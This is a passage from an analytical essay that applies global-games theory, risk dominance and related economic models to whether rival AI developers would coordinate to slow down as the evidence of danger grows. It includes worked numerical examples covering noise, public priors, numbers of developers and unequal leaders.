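The kind of uncertainty the developers face matters more than how cleverly they reason. The elimination can move from one reading to the next because both developers' readings are about the same danger. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with a stag hunt in which each hunter has an independent chance of coming across a hare. The hunters can keep cooperating as long as that chance is small. Suppose, similarly, that both developers know that r is 2, but each has a 10 percent chance of having a private reason to proceed anyway, such as a desperate need for revenue. If its rival plans to slow unless it has such a reason, a developer can be 90 percent confident that the rival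 will slow, and it needs only 75 percent confidence to slow too. Both slowing is therefore still an equilibrium, even though r is well below the cut-off of 2.8, and so is both proceeding.

### Risk dominance, and the case for the better equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten's concept of risk dominance gives the same threshold. For two identical players, it reduces to the even-odds test from the recipe. In general, the test multiplies the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. At r = 2.5, a developer loses 1 by abandoning joint slowing and 1.375 by abandoning joint proceeding. The products are 1 and about 1.89, so proceeding is risk-dominant. At r = 3, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25 and the products are 2.25 and about 1.56, so slowing is risk-dominant. The products are equal at r = 2.8, where each loss is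 1.3.

Multiplying the losses is useful only when the developers differ, because with identical developers, comparing the losses gives the same result. Global games and risk dominance give the same cut-off with two players, but Van Damme and Carlsson show that they generally give different cut-offs with three or more.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory ranks payoff dominance above risk dominance, so if one equilibrium is better for everybody, the players should choose it. By that standard, the developers would slow from r = 1.5 upwards. A decent argument for this view, which van Damme and Carlsson trace to Thomas Schelling, is that the players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, so they should be able to reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the group itself is rational, when the theory ought to explain what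 the group does by what its members have reason to do. Each developer may agree that joint slowing is better and still have no reason to believe that its rival is about to slow.

The two standards give different results only when r is between 1.5 and 2.8. Below that range nobody slows under either standard, and above it developers should slow under both.

### What raises the cut-off, and what the gap costs

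Under the formula, the gap between a lone developer's threshold of 1 and the cut-off of 2.8 has three parts. With no lead to gain and no ground to lose (g = L = 0), the cut-off is 2/1.25 = 1.6. This is above 1 because a developer that holds back may find that its rival has proceeded, in which case most of the danger remains. A lead gain of 0.5 adds 0.4, and a lone-slowdown loss of 1 adds the remaining 0.8.

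An extra unit of g therefore raises the cut-off by exactly as much as an extra unit of L, but only g also raises the level of danger at which joint slowing first becomes an equilibrium. If g rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the cut-off goes from 2.8 to 3.6 and that level goes from 1.5 to 2.5. The developers are more tempted to race, and more trust would not help with most of the increase in the cut-off. If L rises from 1 to 2 instead, the cut-off is again 3.6, but joint slowing is still an equilibrium from 1.5 upwards, so the whole increase is due to fear of slowing alone. Axios and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were mostly describing this fear, which can keep the developers racing through a range of danger in which neither wants to exploit the other.

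When r is between 1.5 and 2.8, both developers proceed and each gets 1 − 1.25r, when each could have had 0. The loss is 0.875 at the bottom of this gap, 1.5 at r = 2 and 2.5 at the top. If the danger is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, each developer loses 1.69 on average. For the company in the example, that is $169 billion, more than the $100 billion that made proceeding attractive. These figures exclude losses to the public.

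The developers also do worse than they could between r = 0.8 and r = 1.5, by at most 0.875 each. In that range, a developer would proceed even if it were certain that its rival would slow, so the loss comes from temptation and would remain even if they trusted each other completely. Morris and Shin find a similar gap in an example where two people decide whether to invest. Investing together is worthwhile whenever the state of the economy is above 0, but they invest only when it is above 0.5.

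Developers may be able to reach the efficient outcome by telling each other what they have seen, depending on what each wants the other to do. Morris and Shin discuss this using Baliga and Morris's work on "cheap talk", meaning statements that bind nobody and do not directly affect payoffs. Honest talk can produce the efficient outcome if a player who does not intend to cooperate has no wish for the other to cooperate. It cannot do so if every player wants the other to cooperate regardless, because everyone then has a reason to say whatever will persuade the other to cooperate.

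The running example is of the unfavourable kind. A developer that has decided to proceed at r = 2 gets −0.5 if its rival slows and −1.5 if its rival proceeds. It wants the rival to slow even though it will not slow itself, so it has a reason to exaggerate how alarming its evidence is. A rival that understands this will discount the warning. Developers therefore cannot simply take each other's word about their evidence, though Morris and Shin note that a partial exchange may still improve on silence.

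### If the second developer adds no danger

The elimination from above starts at the level of danger at which slowing becomes dominant, which is (1 + L)/k = 8 in the running example. If k = 0, the elimination cannot start, because a developer whose rival proceeds loses 1 + L = 2 by slowing, however great the danger.

When k = 0, the rounds from below still rule out slowing at every reading below 2 + g + L = 3.5. But no rounds from above rule out continuing at high readings, so "slow above 3.5" and "never slow" are both equilibria. Private noise therefore sets a minimum for how alarming the evidence must be before anyone slows, but no level at which developers must slow. The flammable house has the same problem. Conitzer explains why both tenants light candles by appealing to habit, and global games provide no better explanation when k = 0.

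A tiny k satisfies the formula, which requires only that k be above 0, but it makes the prediction depend heavily on an outlandish possibility. With k = 0.05 the cut-off is 3.33, and with k = 0.01 it is 3.47, both close to the values for a moderate k. However, the danger at which slowing becomes dominant rises from 8 to 40 and then to 200. Morris and Shin point out that the possibility of a rival with a dominant strategy affects what players do however small the noise is. The prediction for a developer reading 4 thus depends on both developers taking seriously a danger of 40 or 200, and on every step in the reasoning from there down to 4.

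Even k = 0.25 may be too small for a company that counts only its own losses. If a disaster costs the company $1 trillion and proceeding is worth $100 billion, a danger of r = 8 means an 80 percent chance of disaster from one developer and 100 percent from both. The danger cannot go above 8, because the chance from both cannot exceed 100 percent. The company is therefore never strictly better off slowing while its rival proceeds, and "always proceed" survives. For a chief executive who counts $3 trillion of harm, r reaches 8 at a 27 percent chance of disaster from one developer. Whether the single cut-off exists may therefore depend on whether the people deciding count harm to anyone besides their shareholders.

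Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, explicitly assumes that dominance regions exist and warns that this assumption may fail when payoffs result from earlier decisions. An AI developer's earlier investments, for example, could make it so dependent on the race that no level of danger would stop it. But a government that was sure to step in at some level of danger could create a region where slowing is the best choice whatever other developers do.

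### If the prize grows with the danger

So far we have raised r while holding g and L fixed. But a developer learns about the danger by seeing how strongly AI is speeding up AI research, and the same evidence suggests that whoever is ahead will get further ahead. Evidence of greater danger may therefore also make it more tempting to continue.

Suppose, to isolate this effect, that L is 0 and k is still 0.25. With no lead gain, the cut-off is 1.6. Now suppose the lead gain is half the danger, so that g = 0.5r. A developer then gains 0.5r − 1 by slowing if its rival slows, and 0.25r − 1 if its rival proceeds. If the rival is equally likely to do either, the expected gain from slowing is zero when 0.75r = 2, so the cut-off is about 2.67. A developer needs evidence of two-thirds more danger before it slows, because evidence of greater danger is also evidence of a larger lead gain.

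Most of the increase comes from the temptation to race while the other developer slows. Without a lead gain, joint slowing is an equilibrium from r = 1 upwards. With g = 0.5r, it becomes one only at r = 2. With g = 0.75r, it becomes one only at r = 4, which is also where slowing becomes dominant. That removes the coordination band, so a global game has no coordination problem left to solve. Even two developers that trusted each other completely would race below r = 4.

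If the lead gain grows as fast as r, a developer whose rival slows always loses 1 by slowing too, so no evidence of danger, however strong, can make joint slowing an equilibrium. At best, one developer slows while the other proceeds, as in a game of chicken. With k = 0.25, this requires r above 4.

The ordinary benefit of proceeding could grow as well. Since r is harm measured in units of that benefit, the two increases can cancel out. If faster AI research raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 20 percent and the value of proceeding from $100 billion to $200 billion, the company's r stays at 1. The company may be more frightened than before, but it is no closer to its cut-off for slowing. This makes the link between acceleration and r the weakest part of the model. The argument for a threshold works only if harm grows faster than the benefit, and people who agree about how fast AI is improving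 could easily disagree about that.

### Temptation and fear in a model of war

The closest application in security studies is a model of surprise attacks. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two armed groups that choose in each period between peace and attack. As long as both choose peace, both benefit and the game continues. An attack ends the peace, after which the payoffs are fixed. Striking first is better than a simultaneous attack, which is better than being the victim. Each group has its own very accurate but imperfect estimate of how much peace is worth.

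Chassang and Padro i Miquel separate two motives for war. The predatory motive is what a group would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the preemptive motive is what it would gain by attacking an opponent that is about to attack. In the running example, these are the gain from proceeding while the rival slows (1 + g − r) and the gain from proceeding while the rival proceeds (1 + L − kr). If everyone knows the value of peace, only the predatory motive determines whether peace is possible. If identical groups each have a private reading of that value, peace is possible only if the two motives add up to less than zero. With the developers' payoffs, this condition becomes r > (2 + g + L)/(1 + k), the same cut-off as before.

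The preemptive motive matters even when readings are so accurate that a peaceful group almost never suffers a surprise attack. Similarly, when noise is very small, developers hardly ever slow alone, but the loss from doing so, L, still accounts for 0.8 of the cut-off of 2.8.

More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, including the side that strikes first. Under common knowledge this always helps to keep the peace, but under private readings it can make peace less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lasting peace is worth 10, striking first 8, a simultaneous attack 4 and being the victim 3. The predatory motive is −2 and the preemptive motive 1, so peace holds. New weapons then lower the last three payoffs to 7, 3 and −1. Attacking a peaceful neighbour becomes less attractive, with a predatory motive of −3. But the preemptive motive rises to 4, because being caught unprepared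 is now much worse than fighting, and peace fails.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that intermediate weapons such as semi-automatic guns can be destabilising, while weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs deter attacks, because if all sides are completely destroyed it hardly matters who struck first. They suggest this could explain both the lack of direct confrontation in the Cold War and the chronic civil wars that many attribute to the spread of guns in Africa. Their model fits both patterns, but they do not test it on data from either.

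An AI policy could go wrong in the same way as the guns. Suppose a measure halved the lead gain to 0.25 but raised the lone-slowdown loss from 1 to 1.5. The cut-off would rise from 2.8 to 3, so developers would keep racing at some levels of danger where they would previously have slowed. Someone who looked only at temptation would still approve of the measure, because joint slowing would become an equilibrium at r = 1.25 instead of 1.5.

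The war model also has the weakness of the k = 0 case. Since fighting back is always better than being the victim, "always attack" is an equilibrium no matter how valuable peace is. Chassang and Padro i Miquel deal with this by studying the most peaceful equilibrium and asking when it survives the noise. Their condition therefore shows when peace is possible but does not guarantee it. For AI developers whose dangers are not additive, r* should likewise be read as the point above which they could slow together if each came to expect the others to slow.

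Two of their other results also depend on the preemptive motive. Unequal strength always makes peace harder under common knowledge, because the stronger side is more tempted to attack. With private readings it can make peace easier, since the strong side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weak side has little to gain from launching one. But the weak side must still be able to do enough damage to deter the strong side. Peacekeepers who arrive late are harmful under common knowledge, because they shorten the punishment that deters an attacker. But they also shorten the victim's suffering, which reduces the need to strike first. A late arrival helps if the victim would otherwise have kept falling further behind, but it can do harm if the victim would soon have been able to retaliate.

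## How does noise in the evidence move the threshold?

The cut-off of 2.8 is based on the assumption that developers have very small errors and start out treating every level of danger as equally likely. Real developers would probably have larger errors, and before looking at their own evidence they would already share some idea of how dangerous self-accelerating AI is likely to be. This shared starting belief, called the prior, reflects any public evidence that every developer has seen and knows the others have seen.

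The effect of noise is easier to work out with different payoffs from the running example: k = 1, g = 0 and L = 2. Each developer then adds the full danger r whatever its rival does, and the rival's choice matters only because slowing alone costs 2. The gain from slowing is

r − 1 − 2 × (chance that the rival proceeds).

Proceeding is dominant below r = 1 and slowing is dominant above r = 3. At even odds, the gain is zero when r = 2. This is the investment example from Morris and Shin on a different scale, so their formulas apply.

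If the prior is completely flat, the odds at the cut-off are even, as before, so the cut-off is 2 however noisy the evidence is. But more noise makes the developers' readings more likely to fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the danger is 1.8 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, exactly one developer slows about 4 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this happens about 49 percent of the time.

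### How the prior pulls on the cut-off

Now suppose that the developers share a prior centred on a danger of 1, with a typical error of 1. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the typical error, so the prior has a precision of 1. (A normal distribution allows negative dangers, which would mean that proceeding benefited everyone. That is odd, but it keeps the formulas simple.) The cut-off then depends on how precise the private readings are:

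| Private precision | Typical error | Cut-off reading | Best estimate of danger at the cut-off | Chance that the rival's reading is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.07 | 2.06 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.34 | 2.22 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.40 | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 4.75 | 2.87 | 94% |

In the last row, a developer's reading and the prior are equally informative, so a developer that reads 4.75 estimates the danger at 2.87, halfway between its reading and the prior mean of 1. That is also its best guess of what its rival has read, and it sees a 94 percent chance that the rival has read less than 4.75 and will proceed. The remaining 6 percent chance that the rival will slow is just enough to justify slowing at an estimated danger of 2.87.

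A developer with a reading of 4.5 estimates the danger at 2.75. It would slow if it saw a 12.5 percent chance that its rival would slow too, but it puts that chance at only about 5 percent, so it proceeds. Both developers could be in this position at once, each wrongly assuming that the other has seen less alarming evidence.

The prior therefore raises the cut-off from 2 to 4.75 in two ways. Each developer discounts its own reading, so it needs a reading of 3 to reach an estimate of 2, which adds 1. Each developer also expects its rival to be calmer, which adds the other 1.75. When private precision is 100, the two effects add only about 0.01 and 0.06.

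Noise in the evidence has a large effect on behaviour. When the danger is 3, slowing is at least as good as proceeding whatever the rival does. At that danger, a developer with a private precision of 100 is almost certain to slow, but one with a private precision of 1 slows only 4 percent of the time.

The calculation behind the table uses m for the mean of the prior, α for its precision and β for the precision of each private reading. A developer with reading x has a best estimate of (αm + βx)/(α + β). Let e be the best estimate at the cut-off. A developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between slowing and proceeding, which gives

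e = 1 + 2Φ[c(e − m)], where c = α√[(α + β)/(β(α + 2β))].

Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into the probability that the rival's reading is below the cut-off. As β grows, c shrinks towards zero, Φ approaches one half and e approaches 2. This is why the prior stops mattering once private evidence is accurate enough.

An alarming prior lowers the cut-off. With both precisions at 1, the cut-off is 4.75 when the prior is centred on 1, 2 when it is centred on 2, and −0.75 when it is centred on 3. In the last case, a developer may slow down even though its own evidence is reassuring, because it expects its rival to have seen something worse.

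Each of these steps changes the cut-off by 2.75. If developers used the prior only to estimate the danger, each step would change the cut-off by 1, because a developer would need a reading 1 lower to reach the same estimate. The rest of the change arises because each developer also uses the prior to draw conclusions about its rival. Morris and Shin call the ratio of the full effect to the direct effect on the danger estimate the publicity multiplier. In this example, it is about 4.7 for small changes around a prior mean of 2.

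They suggest that this multiplier could explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that merely state the obvious. A trader who hears the announcement also learns what other traders have heard. They also cite Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, American football's championship game. Advertisers pay more per viewer to reach its huge audience, and Chwe found that the premium comes from sellers of products that people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers or beer, but not batteries. This evidence is indirect but fits the theory that people value knowing what everyone else has seen.

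### When public evidence brings back several equilibria

If the public evidence is precise enough compared with the private evidence, there is no longer a single cut-off. In this example, Morris and Shin's condition for a single cut-off at every possible prior mean becomes

4α²(α + β)/[β(α + 2β)] ≤ 2π, or about 6.28.

The left side is 2.67 when both precisions are 1, so the condition holds. If the prior has a mean of 2 and a precision of 4, and private precision stays at 1, the left side rises to 53.3 and there are three equilibria, with cut-offs of about −3, 2 and 7.

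The developers almost always slow if the cut-off is −3 and almost always proceed if it is 7. In either case, a developer has about a four-in-a-million chance of getting a reading that makes it do otherwise. Because each knows roughly what the other believes about the danger, they again face a coordination game in which their payoffs and evidence do not determine whether they slow or proceed.

The condition compares two effects of raising the cut-off. A developer at a higher cut-off estimates a greater danger, which makes slowing more attractive. But if the prior is precise, the developer also becomes much more confident that the rival's reading is below the cut-off, which makes slowing less attractive. If the first effect is always stronger, there is only one cut-off. The 4 in the formula is L squared, since g is 0, so a larger loss from slowing alone makes the condition harder to meet. If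 L were 4 and both precisions were 1, the left side would be 10.7 and the condition would fail.

When the condition fails, several equilibria exist only for some prior means. With precisions of 4 and 1, the mean must be between about 1.54 and 2.46. If the mean is 1, the only cut-off is a reading of 11. The shared belief that the danger is moderate is then so strong that a developer slows only when its own estimate reaches 3, at which point it would slow even if its rival did not.

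More precise private evidence can restore the single cut-off, but its precision has to rise much faster than that of the public evidence. A prior precision of 4 requires a private precision of at least 6.3, while a prior precision of 40 requires at least 528. If public knowledge is also improving, a developer's private tests could become more accurate every year while the theory's prediction becomes less definite.

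### The electronic mail game

Public evidence has this effect because it can create common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a long chain of private confirmations is no substitute for common knowledge. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) gives a version of this result that is easy to apply to the two developers.

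The danger is either 0.2 or 1.8, with equal probability, and only the first developer learns which. If it is 1.8, the first developer's computer automatically emails the second developer's. Each computer then confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message is lost. Each message has a 50 percent chance of being lost.

At a danger of 0.2, the first developer proceeds whatever its rival does. If the second developer receives no message, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the danger is 0.2 and no message was sent. It therefore estimates the danger at about 0.73 and proceeds too.

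Suppose that the first developer knows the danger is 1.8 but gets no reply. Either its message or the reply was lost, and the first is twice as likely, so it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the second developer received nothing and will proceed. At a danger of 1.8, a developer needs to be 60 percent confident that its rival will slow before it will slow too, so the first developer proceeds. The same reasoning applies to a second developer that received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more, and to each later step in the chain. Neither developer slows even after a thousand messages, although both know that each would gain 0.8 by slowing together instead of proceeding alone.

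A more reliable email system does not help the developers coordinate. When a developer is waiting for a reply, its own last message is always more likely to have been lost than the reply, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. The developer is therefore never more than 50 percent confident that its rival has got far enough along the chain of messages. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, found that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

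Private readings of the danger have the same weakness, and greater accuracy only makes the chain longer. Suppose the prior is flat and both developers read 1.8. Each is then at least 90 percent sure that the danger is above 1, at least 90 percent sure that both are that sure, and so on for four levels if the typical error is 0.1, or 44 if it is 0.01. Morris and Shin show that with such readings, the developers cannot be more than 50 percent confident at every level of the chain that the danger exceeds a given value, whatever that value is. Both therefore proceed at 1.8, as they do in the electronic mail game.

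### Other small changes, other outcomes

Both examples favour the risk-dominant action, which at a danger of 1.8 is to proceed. Weinstein and Yildiz object that this result depends on the kind of uncertainty the theorist adds. They rerun the electronic mail game with a very high danger in place of the low one. For the developers, this would be 3.4, at which the first developer slows whatever its rival does.

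If the second developer hears nothing, it now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the danger is 3.4 and that its rival is slowing, so it slows. If the first developer knows the danger is 1.8 but gets no reply, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival heard nothing and will slow. That is more than the 60 percent it needs, so it slows too. Slowing spreads along the chain exactly as proceeding did before.

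After many messages, the developers in the two versions have nearly the same beliefs. In both versions, each developer knows that the danger is 1.8, knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. The beliefs differ between versions only at still higher levels, yet both developers must proceed in one version and both must slow in the other.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is true very generally. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination of actions that cannot be best responses. If a player has more than one rationalizable action, an arbitrarily small change in the player's beliefs, including beliefs about others' beliefs, can make any one of them the only rationalizable action. The proof assumes that each action is dominant in some possible circumstances. So an analyst who can learn only the first few levels of developers' beliefs about each other cannot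 rule out either outcome anywhere in the coordination band.

Public evidence can reverse the outcome in the same way, as an example based on Morris and Shin shows. Suppose that the danger is 2.5 and each developer's own reading has a typical error of only 0.01. With a flat prior, both slow. If public evidence instead points to a danger of 1, with a typical error of 0.1, the developers' estimates fall only to about 2.49, but the cut-off rises to 2.82, so both proceed. A developer that reads 2.82 expects its rival's reading to be only 0.018 lower. But it can predict that reading with a typical error of about 0.014, so it is 90 percent sure that the rival is below the cut-off.

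Weinstein and Yildiz extend the objection to repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*. They show that small changes in beliefs can select any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Repeated dealings between developers would not by themselves make the prediction more reliable.

### How much of the threshold survives?

One reply is that some of these changes are not small. In the last example, a danger of 2.5 is 15 standard deviations from what the public evidence suggested. In the electronic mail game, the danger is 1.8 only half the time. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris allow only changes that leave the original payoffs almost certain before anyone receives private information. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that, on this stricter test, a nearby game can select the risk-dominant action but cannot select the other.

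Suppose each of the developers' emails has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting lost. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the danger is 0.2 instead of 1.8 is then enough to prevent both developers from ever slowing. Forcing them to slow is much harder, because the emails would have to get lost at least a third of the time for the developers to be 60 percent confident at each step. But when emails are that unreliable, hearing nothing is weak evidence that the danger is 3.4, so a danger of 3.4 would need a prior probability of at least one in seven.

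Weinstein and Yildiz answer that the stricter test suits situations in which players actually start with a known set of probabilities (the prior) and then receive private information. In many situations, people simply have beliefs about the world and each other, and the prior is a fiction that makes the mathematics easier. AI developers seem closer to this second case, because they have no record of earlier intelligence explosions from which to learn how often the danger is 0.2 or 3.4, or how accurate a rival's tests usually are. Morris and Shin concede that it is hard to defend the assumption that everyone knows the prior and the distribution of errors, when the theory was meant to avoid assuming that everyone knows the danger.

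Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, replies instead that the objection relaxes essentially all common knowledge about payoffs, which is more than a reasonable test should require in many settings. This is a fair point about games whose rules limit what players could want, but it helps little here because a global game already needs both dominance regions, and the emails required nothing more. If k = 0, no change in beliefs about the danger can force developers to slow, but then there is no single cut-off to defend either.

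The most useful reply is *Common belief foundations of global games* (2016), which Morris and Shin wrote with Yildiz, who had criticised their theory. The paper traces the single prediction to rank beliefs, which here are the probabilities that each developer gives to being the more alarmed of the two. If the developers are nearly certain what these beliefs are, nearly certain that both are nearly certain, and so on, only one action is rationalizable. The usual assumption of small random errors is one way to arrive at rank beliefs of 50 percent.

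This replaces a question about endless levels of belief with one that somebody could ask a company: when your own evidence alarms you, how likely do you think it is that your rival is less alarmed? If both developers answer 50 percent, the cut-off in this section's example is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Suppose instead that each developer considers itself the more safety-conscious one and always thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival is less alarmed, and that both know this about each other. They cannot both be right, but the cut-off would then be 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, however accurately they measured the danger.

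## What changes when the developers are few, large and unequal?

The running example has two identical developers, but in reality there are more than two frontier developers, and some are ahead of others. The number of developers is the easier difference to add to the model. Suppose n identical developers each choose whether to slow, and the danger disappears only if all of them do. One developer proceeding alone creates a danger of r, and each further one adds kr. A developer gets the lead gain g if it proceeds while every rival slows, and suffers the loss L if it slows while at least one rival proceeds.

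The gain from slowing is then r − 1 − g if every rival slows and kr − 1 − L otherwise, as with two developers, but the odds of each case are different. With small errors and a flat prior, a developer whose reading is at the cut-off is equally likely to hold any rank among the n, from most alarmed to least. The rivals that are more alarmed will slow, so it treats every number of slowing rivals, from none to n − 1, as equally likely. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) describes using these equal odds as the easy way to solve any global game with identical players and two actions.

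All the rivals slow in only one of these n cases, so the developer at the cut-off is indifferent when r − 1 − g + (n − 1)(kr − 1 − L) = 0. This gives

r* = (n + g + (n − 1)L)/(1 + k(n − 1)).

| Developers | Chance that all rivals slow | Cut-off if k = 0.25 | Cut-off if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.8 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 33% | 3.67 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 20% | 4.75 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 6 | 1.95 |
| Very many | Near 0% | 8 | 2 |

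Joint slowing is an equilibrium whenever r is at least 1.5, however many developers there are. Adding developers therefore widens the range of r in which they race even though all of them would prefer to stop. At r = 4, two developers slow and each gets 0, whereas five developers proceed and each gets 1 − 2 × 4 = −7.

The number of developers hardly matters when k is 1, because each developer that slows removes a full share of the danger whatever the others do, but it matters a lot when k is small and most of the benefit depends on every developer slowing. With very many developers, the cut-off then reaches 8, the level at which a developer would slow even if nobody else did, so coordination no longer helps at all.

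For the chief executive who counts $3 trillion of harm, going from two developers to five raises the cut-off from a 9 percent to a 16 percent chance of disaster from one developer's work. For the company that counts only its own $1 trillion, the highest possible r falls from 8 to 5, because five developers are together twice as dangerous as one. An r of 5 is well below the level at which slowing becomes dominant, so "always proceed" remains an equilibrium.

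The figure of 4.75 also depends on g and L being all-or-nothing. In van Damme and Carlsson's n-player stag hunt, the payoff from the risky action rises with each additional player who chooses it. If a developer's lead gain grew with the share of rivals that slowed, and its loss with the share that proceeded, the cut-off for five developers would be 4.38. In Polborn's contest, by contrast, competitors are most reckless when there are only two. A merger of two developers could therefore make it easier for the developers to agree to stop, but also intensify the race if they continue.

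### A leader and a laggard

Now suppose there are again two developers, but one is ahead. The leader gains little more by proceeding alone and keeps part of its lead if it slows alone, so let its g be 0.2 and its L be 0.5. The laggard could overtake the leader if only the leader slowed, and could drop out of contention if it slowed alone, so let its g be 1 and its L be 2. Both face the same danger r, with k = 0.25.

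With small noise, risk dominance still settles the outcome, but because the developers differ, the test has to compare the products of their losses. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, derive this test as the two-player case of a more general condition. The products are equal when

(r − 1.2)(r − 2) = (1.5 − 0.25r)(3 − 0.25r),

which gives a threshold of about 2.97.

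| At r = 2.97 | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from abandoning joint slowing | 1.77 | 0.97 |
| Loss from slowing alone | 0.76 | 2.26 |
| Confidence needed that the other will slow | 30% | 70% |

Two leaders of this kind would slow at 2.16, two such laggards at 4, and two developers with the average values of g and L at 3.08. Inequality therefore lowers the threshold here, but only slightly.

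The levels of confidence that the two developers need add up to 100 percent because, as the noise shrinks, their cut-offs come so close together that each developer, at its own cut-off, is unsure whether the other is slowing. The leader needs only a 30 percent chance that the laggard is slowing, so its cut-off is slightly lower. This gives the laggard, at its own cut-off, a 70 percent chance that the leader is slowing. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the two cut-offs are only about 0.07 apart, so the leader rarely slows alone.

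### Whose incentives count most

Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, ask whom a sponsor should subsidise to get people with different incentives to join a common project. They conclude that the sponsor should subsidise people whose choices strongly affect others but who are little affected by what others do.

The reason is that the players' expectations of success add up to a fixed total, as the leader's and laggard's 30 and 70 percent do. In a working-paper version, Steiner and Sákovics (2009) call each player's expectation a "sentiment" and show that the sum of the sentiments is constant, so one player can be more confident only if others are less confident. A player with little to gain from success joins only if it has a large share of the total confidence. Making it easier for that player to join reduces the share it needs, which lets the others be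 more confident.

In the example, the leader is less sensitive to the laggard's choice than the laggard is to the leader's. The laggard's slowing raises the leader's gain from slowing by 0.75r + 0.3, while the leader's slowing raises the laggard's gain by 0.75r + 1. If proceeding became 0.2 less attractive to the leader alone, whatever the laggard did, the threshold would fall from 2.97 to 2.78. The same change for the laggard would lower it only to 2.82.

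The difference is larger for fear of slowing alone. Taking 0.5 off the leader's L lowers the threshold to 2.59, but taking 0.5 off the laggard's lowers it only to 2.85. For temptation the order is reversed. Taking 0.2 off the laggard's g lowers the threshold to 2.87, while taking 0.2 off the leader's lowers it to 2.91. The effect depends on the proportional change in the two products, so a given change has the most effect where the loss it alters is already small. The laggard has more of both fear and temptation, but a policy to reduce fear should start with the leader. A policy to reduce temptation should start with the laggard.

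### When three or more unequal developers face each other

With two developers and two actions, the shape of the errors does not matter once they are small enough, so the threshold would still be 2.97 whether they were uniform, normal or lopsided. The shape can matter with three developers, although *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) gives conditions on the payoffs under which it does not.

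In a three-player example from Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, applied here to AI developers, each developer has a main rival: A watches B most closely, B watches C and C watches A. With invented numbers, slowing has a fixed cost and brings a developer a benefit of 0 if neither rival slows, 1 if only the lesser rival does, 4 if only the main rival does and 5 if both do. If the cost is below 2, all three slow under any distribution of errors, and if it is above 3, none do.

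Between 2 and 3, the result depends on which developers tend to be more alarmed than which others. When a developer is at the cut-off, neither rival slows if it is the most alarmed of the three, one does if it is in the middle, and both do if it is the least alarmed. Suppose each developer is equally likely to hold each rank. If the errors always leave the middle developer less alarmed than its main rival, the average benefit is (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3, and all three slow. If they always leave it less alarmed than its lesser rival instead, the average is (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2, and all three proceed.

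Predicting how several unequal AI companies will behave therefore requires knowing how their errors are related, for example whether two of them use similar tests and tend to be wrong together. Outsiders would struggle to learn this, since they barely know what the companies measure. But they would not need to know which part of the payoffs the companies are uncertain about. Basteck and colleagues prove that, under the usual conditions and for a given distribution of errors, the outcome depends only on the payoffs at the true state of the world, so it doesn't matter whether the players are uncertain about the danger or, say, the size of the lead gain.

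### One large player among many small ones

The most developed theory of a large player in a global game concerns currency speculation. During the Asian crisis of 1997, Malaysia's prime minister Mahathir Mohamad argued bitterly in public with the financier George Soros over the role of large traders. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) extends Morris and Shin's model of currency attacks to study whether one large trader could matter. This trader controls a share λ of the selling power, and the rest belongs to traders too small to matter individually. An attack succeeds if the share of selling power behind it is at least θ, the strength of the economy. Attacking costs t, and a successful attack pays 1, so a trader attacks only if the chance of success is at least t.

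For AI developers, θ would be the share of the industry that must slow for the danger to pass, and t the confidence a developer needs before it joins. Suppose t is 40 percent and everyone's readings are very accurate. If all the developers are small, they slow as long as the slowdown needs no more than 60 percent of the industry. If one developer controls half the industry and its readings are far more accurate than the others', that limit rises to 80 percent. If its readings are far less accurate, the limit is 67 percent.

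The large player changes the outcome mainly by making the small players bolder. They can rely on it only if it is likely to act when its weight would decide the outcome, and a poorly informed large player is not. With a share of 30 percent instead of half, the large player raises the limit to 72 percent if it is much better informed than the small players, and leaves it at 60 percent if it is much worse informed. As readings become almost perfectly accurate, better information for the large player always makes an attack more likely. Greater size does not always have this effect, and a small increase in λ can even reduce the number of attacks, though never below the number with no large player.

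The large player is much more powerful when it moves first and the others can see what it does. If it is much better informed than they are, they follow it blindly and its size doesn't matter. If it is much worse informed and controls half the industry, a slowdown can succeed at up to 80 percent if the others have seen it slow down, but only at up to 30 percent if they have seen it carry on.

When readings are not very accurate, the results are less clear-cut and Corsetti and colleagues rely on numerical simulations, which mostly agree with the results for very accurate readings. The historical evidence is less clear than the theory. A study group of the Financial Stability Forum could not agree on whether large traders had been pivotal in 1997, and an earlier study by the International Monetary Fund found that hedge funds had been among the last investors to move.

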